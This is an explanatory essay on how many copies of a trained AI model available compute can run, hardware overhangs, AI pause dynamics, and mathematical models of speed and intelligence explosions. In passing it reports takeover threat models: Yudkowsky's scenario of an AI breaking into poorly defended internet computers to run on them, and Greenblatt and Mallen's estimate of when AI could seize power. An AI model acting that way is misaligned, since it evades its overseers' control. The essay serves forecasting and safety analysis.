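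Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. A developer has to put trillions of tokens through the model within a few months, so the cluster processes huge numbers of them in parallel, while a single copy writes a few dozen a second. Each token also takes about three times as much compute in training, because the computer has to calculate how to adjust the weights as well as what the model predicts.

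Once a developer finishes training a large model, it could run hundreds of thousands or millions of copies on the same chips. A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP over 100 days uses 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day. (Epoch AI estimates that one large OpenAI run took between 90 and 165 days.) If the model needs between 100 and 600 billion FLOP per token, Epoch AI's range for GPT-5, the same daily compute could produce between 8 and 50 trillion tokens. If each copy generates 35 tokens a second, that is enough for roughly 3 to 16 million copies. Chips do less useful work per second when they generate text than when they train, so a more cautious estimate is a quarter of that, or about 700,000 to 4 million copies.

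### What a thousand extra researchers are worth

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, discussed early on how copying could create a "population explosion" of artificial AI researchers, as well as the possibility of faster ones (Chalmers 2010, *The Singularity*). But progress may not rise in proportion to the number of researchers. Growth models represent this with an exponent, λ. If L researchers work side by side, the pace of progress is proportional to L^λ, and a λ below 1 means there is a duplication penalty.

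A thousand researchers working for one year and a hundred working for ten both put in a thousand researcher-years. With λ at 0.5, yearly progress grows with the square root of the number of researchers, so the thousand achieve √1,000 × 1, or about 32 units, and the hundred achieve √100 × 10, or 100 units. The larger group duplicates more work, and its members can't build on results that nobody has found yet, whereas the smaller group can build on each year's findings in the next. This calculation leaves out the separate problem that new ideas get harder to find.

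Copies of one mind might suffer a larger penalty than people do, since minds with identical training are likely to try the same ideas. But the penalty might be smaller if the copies shared their failures quickly, since they would at least avoid repeating them. AI Impacts' excerpt from Bostrom describes a billion copies that synchronise their databases every hour, so that each knows what the others have learned.

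Faster thinking avoids the duplication penalty, because a mind that runs ten times as fast gets through ten times as many successive steps. But the same chips can run fewer copies at higher speeds. SemiAnalysis ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro on GB300 chips in several configurations, from many slow requests to a few fast ones. Counting each request as a copy, the table shows how quickly a fixed number of chips would make research progress, relative to the slowest configuration. The hourly cost is based on SemiAnalysis's estimate of $2.65 per chip.

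| Copies per chip | Tokens per second for each copy | Hardware cost of one copy for an hour | Research pace if λ = 1 | Research pace if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 13 | $0.02 | 1 | 1 |
| 51 | 26 | $0.05 | 0.79 | 1.25 |
| 6.9 | 37 | $0.39 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| 0.25 | 73 | $10.60 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

Without a duplication penalty, slow copies are the best use of the chips. With λ at 0.5, it is worth cutting the number of copies by slightly more than half to double their speed. Going much faster isn't worthwhile in either case, because the fastest configuration uses 512 times as much hardware per copy for less than six times the speed. SemiAnalysis found a similarly steep tradeoff when it later tested the refreshed version of the model on GB200 chips. Raising each user's speed from 100 to 200 tokens a second cut a chip's total output about 22-fold.

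Better chips and algorithms can shift this trade-off. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that at the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to use 6% of its compute to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed. It equates that speed with 500 words, or about 660 tokens, a second. Cerebras already claims more than that for a single user, so the speed is the more believable part of the forecast. Running a million copies that fast on so little of one company's hardware would require large efficiency gains, which the forecast assumes.

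### Size and thinking time

Extra compute can also go into making a mind better, instead of running it faster or making more copies of it. Sotala notes that brain size seems to correlate with intelligence among rats, among humans and across species, which suggests that more parallel hardware could make a mind more capable in general. Intelligence clearly depends on more than size, since a sperm whale's brain is about five times as large as a human's.

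Language models have improved with unusual regularity as training compute has grown. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI found that a model's prediction error is proportional to training compute raised to the power −0.05, provided the developer increases model size and data along with compute. Ten times the compute reduces the error by about 11%. Later work revised the exponents and added a minimum error that no amount of compute removes, but the returns still diminish.

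An 11% reduction in prediction error for ten times the money can go with a large increase in what a model can do, as measured by METR's time horizon. The time horizon grew about 3.3× a year from 2019 to 2025, while growth in training compute (5× a year) and better algorithms (3× a year) together multiplied effective compute by about 15 a year. If the relationship is a power law, a tenfold increase in effective compute made the time horizon about 2.7 times as long. Some of that gain probably came from new training methods, which are hard to include in a single measure of compute. Because the gain depends so much on how it is measured, anyone arguing about diminishing returns needs to specify the measure.

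Larger models also run more slowly, because they have more weights to read for every token, and each copy takes up more hardware. Training them runs into a serial limit too. A developer can process more text in parallel, but beyond a certain amount the extra text improves the model less and less, and a bigger model needs more steps in sequence. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* calls this the latency wall. It places the wall on current hardware at 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP or beyond, roughly 6,000 times the compute used to train Grok 4, so it won't constrain training soon.

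Letting a finished model think for longer can raise its score without training a new one. In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. That is about five percentage points per tenfold increase. The score was already close to its maximum, so the gain might be larger on a test with more room to improve. New models can reach a similar score for far less money. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder version, *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 85.0% at $1.87 per puzzle. The previous leader, Gemini 3 Deep Think, scored 84.6% at $13.62.

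Longer thinking takes more serial time, which reduces any speed advantage a digital mind might have had. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its maximum setting takes 208 seconds to start its answer and 19 minutes to finish an average test task, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max)*. The medians for models at similar prices are 15 seconds and 12.5 minutes.

Developers can save time by having a model make many attempts in parallel. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of k independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p at 10%, ten attempts raise the chance of success to 65% and fifty to more than 99%. Extra attempts help only if p is above zero and something can recognise the correct answer. According to *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*, Claude Opus 4.5 used parallel attempts to beat every person who had taken a two-hour engineering exam that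 Anthropic gives job candidates.

### Cheap copies and large organisations

The economist Robin Hanson argued in 1994 and 2008 that copying digital minds would drive wages down to the cost of hardware. As Sotala explains the argument, a new copy is profitable as long as it earns more than it costs to run. Each copy adds to the supply of labour and lowers wages, so copying continues until wages equal the cost of running a copy. The mind willing to work for the least gets copied most. Hanson imagined billions of digital minds living in the volume of a skyscraper, each poor but paying rents that most humans couldn't afford. Together they would control great wealth, if they could co-operate well enough to use it.

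The hardware cost of a copy in the table above ranges from two cents to more than ten dollars an hour, so Hanson's minimum wage depends heavily on speed. Machines can already do some tasks at a much lower cost than humans. Epoch AI estimated that an hour's debugging costs $50 to $100 from a software engineer and $1 to $10 from GPT-5.

The argument doesn't establish how quickly the gap would close, or whether it would close through falling wages or rising hardware prices. If hardware is scarce, competition for it could push its price up towards what copies earn, and most of the profit would go to the chips' owners. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to generate tokens is growing 3.4× a year, while demand seems to be growing about 10×. It calls the comparison highly uncertain, but if the estimate is right, the price of using large models will rise. Wages could then stay well above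 two cents an hour while the shortage lasts.

Cheap copies also strengthen Bach's objection that corporations and governments already have superhuman powers. A company that hires ten times as many researchers gains by a factor of 10^λ, just as a developer does by making ten times as many copies. Organisations also have ways to correct individual bias, such as peer review, but Sotala notes that they add biases of their own, such as groupthink, and that small interest groups can take over their goals.

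The difference Sotala pointed to, serial speed, can still be large. If a project has ten steps that each take a year of thought and build on the one before, a company needs ten years however many people it employs. Minds that think ten times as fast need one year, provided the steps don't involve waiting for experiments. At 50 tokens a second, today's models can take more than an hour to do work that takes a person an hour, so Bach's comparison still describes them fairly well on hard problems. It would fit much less well if models could do the same work at 750 tokens a second.

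## Hardware that is waiting when the software arrives

How much hardware is available to the first digital mind depends on whether its makers had been waiting for hardware or for software. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) begins with an argument that Solomonoff, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the novelist Vernor Vinge had each made a version of. Its first premise is that hardware will keep improving exponentially, so more processing power than a human brain has will be cheap within a few decades. Its second is that programmers will then probably write the software for human-level AI within about two more decades. The conclusion is that human-level AI should exist before 2060.

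Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a summary of a talk the two gave, adds the premise that human-level AI leads to an intelligence explosion. It also allows 30 years for developing the software, which puts the explosion in 2070. Sandberg found the hardware premise pretty plausible and the explosion premise moderately plausible. Critics usually attack the software premise, because people can have a fast computer without knowing how to program a mind.

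The evidence on that premise was mixed. Better hardware had clearly helped with chess, text processing and computer vision, and it let researchers use larger datasets. But since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, while machine intelligence had not improved as radically. Sandberg suspected a serial bottleneck. AI might need rare insights, and experiments whose results researchers need before they can continue. In that case, more people and faster computers would do little to make AI arrive sooner.

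### Early and soft, or late and sharp

If the software is easy and hardware is the last obstacle, the first digital mind arrives as soon as some project can afford a large enough computer. It uses nearly all of that computer's capacity. Its makers can't run a second copy until prices fall, so at first an intelligence explosion can go no faster than hardware improves.

If the software is hard to develop, hardware keeps improving for years after a big enough computer becomes affordable. When developers find the missing insight, they can then run many copies of a mind at once, or a faster or larger mind. Sandberg concluded that optimists about software should expect an early and fairly smooth takeoff, while pessimists should expect a late and very sharp one. He thought it was hard to argue coherently for a takeoff that was both late and smooth.

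If software arrives T years after the hardware to run one mind became affordable, and price-performance doubles every d years, the same budget runs 2^(T/d) minds, which gives the size of the overhang. With a 20-year wait and a two-year doubling time, that is 2¹⁰, or 1,024 minds.

| Growth in price-performance | Minds after a 10-year wait | Minds after a 20-year wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.49× a year, the recent rate for AI chips | 54 | 2,900 |
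| Doubling every two years | 32 | 1,024 |
| Doubling every four years | 6 | 32 |
| Doubling every two years, then no growth after year 5 | 6 | 6 |

The last row is an exception to Sandberg's conclusion. If hardware stops improving soon after it becomes good enough, the overhang is only sixfold even if the software takes another 50 years. A late and fairly smooth takeoff is therefore possible, but only if hardware growth has ended or nearly ended.

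The calculation also assumes a fixed budget. A project that has just demonstrated a working digital mind could probably raise much more money, and with ten times the budget it could run ten times as many minds, whichever obstacle was overcome last. So even an early takeoff could start with a jump in the number of minds, if there are enough chips to buy.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, described a more hostile version in 2008. He imagined an AI running on a thousand processors whose planned self-improvements would take 50 years, until it breaks into poorly defended computers on the internet and runs on those too. Bostrom adopted the term "hardware overhang" in his 2014 book. In his formula, an overhang lowers recalcitrance because adding hardware to the mind takes little effort.

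AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines the term by whether people can divert hardware to AI, so hardware already in use can count. It also describes the alternative, in which the software comes first and powerful AI stays rare for a while because each system is expensive to run.

### Uploads

An upload needs a scan of a brain, enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model, and a computer to run it. Any of these could come last. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, simulated their development 100,000 times. For each run, he randomly drew how finely the computer must simulate the brain, a budget between $1 million and $1 billion, a future trend in computing price-performance, and the dates when scanning and neuroscience would succeed. Hardware came last in 56% of runs, neuroscience in 35%, and scanning in 8%. When he used a different set of historical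 hardware prices, neuroscience came last in 51% and hardware in 32%.

Sandberg then estimated how many uploads $1 million of computing could run on the day the first one worked. If hardware came last, the number was between 0.001 and 1, because the project could only just afford a single upload. If scanning or neuroscience came last, this limit did not apply. The most typical results were below 1,000, but a quarter of outcomes reached several billion and a tenth reached 10¹⁶. The highest numbers came from runs in which the brain was unexpectedly simple and the breakthrough came after decades of hardware growth. He warns that the inputs are largely his own guesses, so these figures show little beyond how wide the range could be.

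The simulation also complicates the rule that early digital minds mean a soft takeoff. Runs in which hardware came last tended to be late, partly because they included brains that need enormous amounts of computing. The rule holds if we know how much compute a mind needs and are unsure only about when the software will arrive. If the compute requirement is also unknown, digital minds may arrive late because they need a lot of compute, in which case there is no hardware overhang.

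The order in which hardware and neuroscience mature also affects how much warning people get. If hardware comes last, researchers will already be running uploads of small animals, and everyone will be able to see that uploading a human brain only requires more computing power. If neuroscience comes last, success could come suddenly in a field that most people had stopped watching.

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that uploads would probably be safer sooner, because slower processors would make their impact more gradual. They also suggest, less confidently, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, since more uploads would then exist from the start. These recommendations partly conflict, because if scanning comes first and understanding last, hardware keeps improving while neuroscientists work, and the overhang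 grows. The size of the overhang also depends on computer security. If processing time is easy to steal, the overhang includes everyone else's computers, as in Yudkowsky's story, and Eckersley and Sandberg expect uploads to be more destabilising in that case.

Computing may no longer be the main obstacle to uploading. The memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, which relies mostly on a 2025 review of the field, divides the problem into scanning and "functionalization", and doesn't include computing. Sotala cites estimates from a 2008 roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom that an upload would need between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ operations a second. Colossus, which peaks at 2 × 10²⁰, could run about 200 uploads at the lowest estimate, but at the highest, one upload would need 50,000 machines of that size. So a hardware overhang for uploads may already exist, or may be decades away.

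### Measuring an overhang in chess

Chess programs let us measure an overhang directly, because anyone can run new software at the speed of an old computer and see how well it plays. In 1997, IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, using 30 processors and 480 special-purpose chess chips. *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) tested Stockfish 8, a program from 2016, in 10,000 games against slowed-down copies of itself and a range of older programs. It estimated that Stockfish could have reached Kasparov's rating of about 2,850 on a 100 MHz desktop PC from 1994. The gap between what the hardware could do and what the software of the time achieved was at most a little over ten years, or two to three orders of magnitude of compute.

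A follow-up by the same author, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), replaced general ratings of processor speed with measurements of how fast Stockfish runs on old machines, which moved the date to 1997. Ordinary PC programs didn't reach the same level until about 2006, so the gap is still around ten years.

But good software needs a minimum of hardware to be much use. When the follow-up halved Stockfish's compute twelve times, the first four halvings lowered its rating by 97 points in total and the last four lowered it by 899. Modern software's advantage shrinks on very slow machines, so the overhang doesn't keep growing as one goes back to older hardware.

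*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* reports the reverse test, which measures how much more compute an old engine needs to match a new one. The first attempt set Rebel 6, a 1990s program, against Stockfish 14, but Rebel lost all 1,000 games, which made the gap impossible to measure. In a later comparison, Stockfish 3 from 2013 needed 32 times as much compute to match Stockfish 13 from 2021, while good desktop processors had become about eight times as fast. The author attributes between 50% and 70% of the improvement to algorithms, although the test covered only games of 30 seconds or less.

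These experiments show that old hardware could have run much better software, but not that programmers could have written it at the time. Stockfish's developers test changes by playing thousands of fast games, which would have taken far longer on the computers of 1997. Some of the overhang could not have been used at the time, because finding the better software required the later hardware.

Neural networks do worse on old machines. Leela Chess Zero, which evaluates positions with a neural network, needs about twice as much compute as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3,000 on a 1990s processor, and some old computers may not be able to run such a program. If digital minds need specialised chips with a lot of fast memory, the world's billions of ordinary processors add little to the overhang.

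### What deep learning changes

A thousandfold hardware surplus can build up only if hardware improves while AI stays stuck, and that hasn't happened since deep learning took over. In 2010 it was reasonable to imagine it happening for decades while AI researchers waited for an insight. Instead, models have become more capable as developers trained them with more compute. Developers have spent about as much on compute as they could raise, and they put new algorithms into the next large model within months.

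Little of the hardware is idle either. In the spring of 2026, Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck* reported that renting an H100, a chip launched in 2022, cost about 30% more than it had in November. Anthropic was limiting use of its models at busy times, and GitHub had stopped accepting new subscribers to its programming assistant. This fits Epoch AI's estimate that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to generate them. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example of how an AI company might divide its compute, with 64% going to research on making models more capable, 19% to customers and only 7% idle. The idle share covers spares, breakdowns and racks not yet running.

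By AI Impacts' definition, though, hardware that people can divert still counts, and there is a lot of it. The most immediate source is the cluster that trained the model. The chips that trained a large model can immediately run hundreds of thousands or millions of copies of it, far more than the 1,024 minds possible after the 20-year wait. The 2010 argument rested on the assumption that if hardware is the last obstacle, the first mind uses all of it.

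Whether so many copies would make the takeoff abrupt depends on how capable the previous model was. If it was almost as good, the developer was already running it in similar numbers, and the new model is an ordinary upgrade. If it couldn't do the work at all, the developer gains a very large workforce within weeks. Under deep learning, Shulman and Sandberg's early, soft takeoff therefore also requires capabilities to rise smoothly from one model to the next.

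Other companies' chips are a smaller reserve. If OpenAI had acquired every other AI chip in the world at the end of 2025, it would have had roughly nine times as much computing power. The AI safety researchers Greenblatt and Mallen point to chip factories as another reserve. When they wrote, AI accounted for about 15% of the most advanced production at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most leading chips. Converting the rest from phones and other products would raise the output of AI chips almost sevenfold without any new factories. AI chip sales have been growing so fast that ordinary growth would use up this reserve within a few years.

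A sudden gain in efficiency would apply to all existing hardware at once. Algorithms usually become about three times as efficient each year, so a method that made them ten times as efficient overnight would deliver about two years of normal progress. Greenblatt and Mallen consider such a jump possible and compare it to the reasoning models of 2024, which learned to work through problems at length before answering. Developers can adopt a new method much faster than they can build a data centre, so this kind of overhang gives the least warning. It is also the hardest to estimate, because nobody can measure how inefficient current software is until somebody improves it.

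Greenblatt and Mallen estimate about a 60% chance that developers will reach AI capable of seizing power before AI has raised chip production more than tenfold above its trend. That estimate covers several routes, including better algorithms found by AI researchers, so only part of it comes from an overhang. Still, it suggests that they expect existing hardware and its ordinary growth to be enough.

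### Does a pause build up an overhang?

Sandberg wondered in 2010 whether a late breakthrough might justify deliberately slowing Moore's law, and who would want to do that. Most later proposals would stop the training of more powerful models but let hardware keep growing. *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) argues that this raises the chance of a fast takeoff, in which one or a few AIs suddenly become much more capable and gain immense power. Chips accumulate during the pause, while developers aren't allowed to use them for larger models. When the pause ends, developers can do several years of scaling at once.

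*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) quantifies this worry with equations. They cover the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms top experts at virtually all mental work, a period that lasts 18 months at full speed. The equations assume that compute doubles every six months whatever the developer does, and that quadrupling research compute doubles research speed. The table shows the results if a developer stops capability research at the start of this period and later resumes it with its usual share of compute.

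| Length of pause | Growth in compute during the pause | Takeoff after the pause | Delay to the end of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 18 months | none |
| 1 year | 4× | 11 months | 5 months |
| 5 years | 1,024× | 1 month | 43 months |

A year's pause delays the end of the takeoff by only five months, because hardware added during the pause makes research faster once the takeoff starts. After a five-year pause, a transition that would have taken a year and a half takes about a month. These figures come from a scenario with assumed rather than estimated inputs. The five-year case requires compute to quadruple every year, which is doubtful given limits on money and power. With different inputs, a pause would still make the takeoff faster, as long as hardware grows during the pause and nothing restrains developers afterwards.

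Supporters of a pause dispute both conditions. They argue that a serious pause would also stop the growth of large data centres, and that governments wouldn't lift it until there was agreement on safety. They can add that very little extra hardware builds up during a short pause. A widely signed open letter in 2023 called for a six-month pause, and at the current rate the world's stock of AI compute grows about 1.8-fold in that time.

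Their best reply may come from Gan's own equations. A developer that restarts a year late has four times the compute, so it can follow its original schedule with an eighth of its compute instead of half. The takeoff still lasts 18 months, and the developer can use the rest of its compute for safety research. In Gan's scenario, a policy of this kind reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, although both figures depend on assumptions about how dangerous AI is and how well safety research works. The overhang becomes an advantage if someone can hold the developer to that small share of its compute after the pause ends.

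A pause is harder to sustain when there is a rival. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers two countries that both pause while their compute keeps growing. At the start, the country that is six months behind would need 12 months of secret work to reach the other's level. After 24 months, it would need only 5.74 months, because it could do the same research with much more hardware. As compute grows, each side has less time to detect cheating and respond, so both have to spend more on monitoring. With Gan's illustrative costs, the agreement remains worth keeping until month 18.9, or until month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much.

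Larsen and Dean propose slowing research without stopping it. AI companies would publish audited accounts of how they use their compute and move most of it from capability research to serving customers and safety work. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, which they consider too little on its own. The chips would stay in use, but they would still be an overhang. In one of their examples, the share for capability research falls from 64% to 19%, so a company that abandoned the scheme could more than triple its research compute as soon as it turned customers away.

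Customer demand also affects how fast hardware grows during a pause. *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race* (Hsiao, 2026) describes companies that have to pay for each new round of research while securing enough infrastructure for rapidly growing demand. A slowdown could relieve them of some research costs, but they would still need chips for their customers. A pause in training would therefore limit the overhang less than it would if developers bought chips mainly to train new models. It would probably slow hardware growth somewhat without stopping it, and the longer it lasted, the more its safety would depend on the rules for ending it.

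## Digital minds that design their own hardware

Human engineers, helped by software, design the chips that AI systems run on. If digital minds took over that work, each new chip could make its designers faster or more numerous, so the next chip might arrive sooner. This loop is the basis for one of the oldest arguments for an abrupt takeoff. Unlike loops in which AI improves only software, it requires manufacturing new chips in every round.

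### The speed explosion

The best-known version comes from a 1996 article by Yudkowsky, which Chalmers quotes. Suppose researchers need two years of work to double the speed of computers. Digital researchers of human ability finish the first doubling in two years and move onto the new machines. They now think twice as fast, so they do the next two years' work in one. The doubling after that takes six months, then three months, and so on:

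2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Each term covers half the remaining distance to 4, so the total never passes 4. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into four years, and the speed is infinite at the end.

Chalmers named this scenario the speed explosion. He treats it as logically independent of Good's intelligence explosion, since minds could gain either speed or intelligence without the other. If each generation were also 10% more intelligent, speed and intelligence would both become infinite after four years. Yet after ten generations, with about a day and a half of the four years left, the minds would be 1,024 times as fast but only 2.6 times as intelligent.

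Chalmers doesn't expect speed or intelligence to become infinite, because that is physically impossible, but he thinks the argument still gives some reason to expect both to far exceed human levels. Yudkowsky later marked his own article as obsolete and, according to Chalmers, no longer endorses arguments from hardware trends.

The result depends on the doublings getting shorter without limit. The table shows what happens if no doubling can take less than three months.

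| Speed relative to the start | Month reached with no minimum | Month reached with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 24 | 24 |
| 4× | 36 | 36 |
| 8× | 42 | 42 |
| 16× | 45 | 45 |
| 32× | 46.5 | 48 |
| 256× | 47.8 | 57 |
| 65,536× | just under 48 | 81 |
| Infinite | 48 | never |

With the minimum doubling time in place, speed settles into four doublings a year, so it grows exponentially, by a factor of 16 each year. Growth with and without the minimum is identical until month 45, so nobody watching before then could tell which process they were in. Growth of 16-fold a year would still be much faster than that of the world's stock of AI computing power, which is growing about 3.3-fold a year. But if the shortest possible doubling took a year, speed would only double annually.

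### Solomonoff's model

Chalmers credits the speed explosion to Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. Solomonoff's own model works a little differently, because his artificial researchers become more numerous, not faster. It has two equations:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Here c is the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, and x is the computing power a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the rate of spending on artificial researchers. The first equation means that money buys more of them as computing gets cheaper, and the second that computing gets cheaper faster as the community grows. Solomonoff set A so that human researchers alone would double x every four years. Together the equations give

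dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Because of the c² term, c becomes infinite in a finite time for any positive R. If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price would buy as much research capacity as the whole human community has, and c becomes infinite after 4.6 years. With a tenth of the money it takes 11.1 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.5 years. Cutting the budget by 99% therefore makes the process take less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from the feedback.

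Solomonoff thought an R of 0.1 was reasonable. He guessed that the hardware for one human-level machine cost $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand of them would cost $100 billion. After forty years of falling prices, the same machines would cost $100 million, and a project spending $10 million a year could begin the process. He expected the community to grow at least a hundredfold in the following 11 years, though he didn't take the infinity literally. He recognised that prices could keep falling only if engineers kept finding new technologies, as they had when transistors replaced vacuum tubes.

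Solomonoff's version suits modern hardware better than Yudkowsky's. Processor clock speeds have barely risen for twenty years, so a better chip mostly allows more copies of a mind to run, which is all his loop needs. But he assumed that twice as many researchers would make computing improve twice as fast, with no penalty for duplicated work. In an afterthought to the essay, he even suggested that a machine with n times the capacity would be much more than n times as productive, because its parts could share ideas in full detail, while human scientists have to put theirs into words.

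### Moravec's equations

The roboticist Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, reduced the loop to two quantities, the world's knowledge W and the speed of its computers V. He first assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies speed by a constant factor:

V = exp(W)

The gains from separate innovations can multiply. If one discovery halves the work an algorithm needs, another doubles the computation that a given number of circuits can do, and a third doubles the number of circuits that fit on a chip, the three together give an eightfold gain.

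When a constant number of humans do all the research, knowledge grows steadily, so dW/dt = 1. Then W = t and V = exp(t), which is Moore's law. If computers do the research instead, knowledge grows in proportion to their speed:

dW/dt = V = exp(W)

Moving the W terms to one side gives exp(−W) dW = dt. Integrating both sides, and choosing the zero of time to remove the constant, gives −exp(−W) = t. Since V is exp(W),

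V = −1/t

Time is negative in this formula and counts up to zero. Speed is 0.1 at t = −10, 1 at t = −1 and 100 at t = −0.01, and it becomes infinite at t = 0. Each doubling of speed takes half of the remaining time, so this is a smooth version of Yudkowsky's series. If Moore's law starts with a two-year doubling, speed becomes infinite after 2.9 years in the smooth version instead of four, because the researchers benefit from every small gain immediately rather than waiting for a full doubling.

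Moravec considered it more realistic that humans would keep working while computers gradually overtook them. In that case dW/dt = 1 + V, which gives V = 1/(exp(−t) − 1). If human researchers alone would double computing power every two years, as in Moore's law, then computers improve only 3% faster than that ten years before the singularity, a third faster four years before, and twice as fast two years before. Measured progress would therefore show little sign of the singularity until the last few years.

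Moravec then weakened the link between knowledge (W) and computing speed (V), because new knowledge often replaces old knowledge instead of multiplying its effect. If V = W, growth is only exponential. He expected other mild assumptions to prevent a singularity too, and was surprised to find that V = W² still produces one. V can equal W² if the power of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge. With a constant human contribution, dW/dt = W² + 1, so W = tan(t), which goes to infinity as t approaches π/2.

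Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, went on to locate the boundary. He wrote an exponent slightly above 1 as (n + 1)/n and solved

dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n), which gives x = (n/(n − t))ⁿ

The solution becomes infinite at t = n for any exponent above 1, but the date depends heavily on the exponent. If x starts out growing at a rate that would double it in two years, the singularity comes after 2.9 years with an exponent of 2, 29 years with an exponent of 1.1, and almost 290 years with an exponent of 1.01. A model can therefore have a singularity without predicting any abrupt change within a human lifetime.

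### Where these models fit in Sandberg's survey

Sandberg puts Solomonoff's and Moravec's models in the same three categories: accelerating change, self-improving technology and infinite progress. He points out that Solomonoff describes a single technical community from the moment it has near-human machines. Such a model doesn't cover how the community gets those machines or what happens in the rest of the economy, although falling computer prices would affect everyone.

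Sandberg also reports a reply to Moravec from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who found it hard to justify knowledge growing in proportion to its own size raised to a power above 1. Kurzweil compared knowledge to a network, whose value to each user rises only with the logarithm of the number of users. The network's total value is then proportional to the number of users times that logarithm. By analogy, an amount of knowledge W would grow at a rate of something like W log W, which is faster than exponential but never makes W infinite. Sandberg shows that raising the logarithm to any power above 1 brings the singularity back.

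In Kurzweil's model, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computer speed multiplied by the resources available for computing, and those resources grow exponentially regardless of how much knowledge there is. Sandberg questions this last assumption. If knowledge also helped the economy that pays for the computers, the feedback would be stronger and the model would usually become singular.

Several other models in the survey predict fast growth without assuming that computers design computers. In Hanson's model of machine intelligence, the economy doubles in months instead of years, partly because he assumes that computer technology improves faster than other technology, and partly because people can manufacture machine workers to meet demand. Hanson also fitted world output over two million years as a series of exponential periods, with doubling times of 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years. On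 that view, another jump to a faster exponential is more likely than a steady climb to infinity.

One model of city growth is a closer match for chip development. Larger cities produce more wealth and innovation per person, so growth accelerates until resources run short. An innovation can remove the shortage and start another period of growth, but each innovation has to arrive after a shorter interval than the last. Computing has faced a similar demand as it moved from one technology to the next, and a speed explosion would require replacement technologies to arrive at an increasing rate.

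The survey finds that even slightly increasing returns tend to produce radical growth. Singular equations are easy to write, so their number isn't much evidence. Sandberg thinks the important question is whether a model that closely matches reality would behave this way. The physicist Kay Hamacher objected that Moravec's equations leave out competition and the allocation of resources. In Hamacher's alternative model, supply and demand set prices round by round, and the system can settle down, cycle or become chaotic.

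### Using computers and running on them

Engineers already design chips on computers, but Yudkowsky (2008) suggested in *Sustained Strong Recursion* that this feedback has contributed little to Moore's law. He considered what would happen if Intel's engineers were given computers from ten years in the future, sealed so that they couldn't copy the technology. He guessed that the next doubling might take 17 months instead of 18, because computer speed wasn't what held the engineers back.

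Suppose Intel's engineers, customers and investors are all uploads running on its chips, and robots give them hands and senses as fast as their minds. Chips six doublings ahead would make this whole society 64 times as fast, so progress measured by an outside clock would also speed up 64-fold. Yudkowsky's equation for this society is the same as Moravec's. Yudkowsky called the scenario unrealistic and used it to show how much stronger a feedback loop becomes when the researchers run on the chips they design.

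The same speedup applies when progress stalls. Suppose Moore's law would normally stop for ten years while engineers looked for a new technology. Uploads that ran 1,000 times as fast as people would get through those ten years in under four days. This assumes that robots and experiments speed up as much as the minds do. If testing a new material took a month at any thinking speed, the uploads would still have to wait a month for the result.

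A commenter disputed Yudkowsky's guess about Intel, arguing that engineers couldn't simulate a modern chip on old hardware. Yudkowsky answered that Intel could link many old computers together, but conceded that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be harder. Hanson objected that the model left out standard elements of even simple growth models. Both criticisms matter for real chip design, where some steps depend on fast computers and others on capital and equipment.

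In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) asks who would notice a speed explosion. If minds live in a virtual world that speeds up with them, their clocks, neighbours and tools all accelerate by the same factor, so they would notice no change. Outsiders would see the activity quicken. For a while they could record it and play it back slowly, but they would fall further behind and eventually be unable to follow it at all. Efficiently compressed information looks like random noise, so a very advanced virtual society might look like noise too.

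Hutter therefore separates a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion. A society that has only become a million times as fast has no new kinds of thought, and its members need not feel any cleverer. For people outside it, though, the speed alone could produce a hard takeoff, because they would have very little time to respond to anything the society did.

### Improvement in rounds

Moravec's equations treat improvement as continuous, but researchers have to finish a better system before they can use it. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord models this delay by having capability rise in rounds. The generation time is the length of one round, from when a system starts work to when its improved successor does.

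Suppose capability A starts at 1 and each round adds A² to it. Over five rounds it grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than three million. This growth is super-exponential, but capability is still finite after any number of rounds. The matching continuous equation, dA/dt = A², becomes infinite after one unit of time. If a unit is one round, the equation predicts infinite capability when the round-by-round process has only doubled it.

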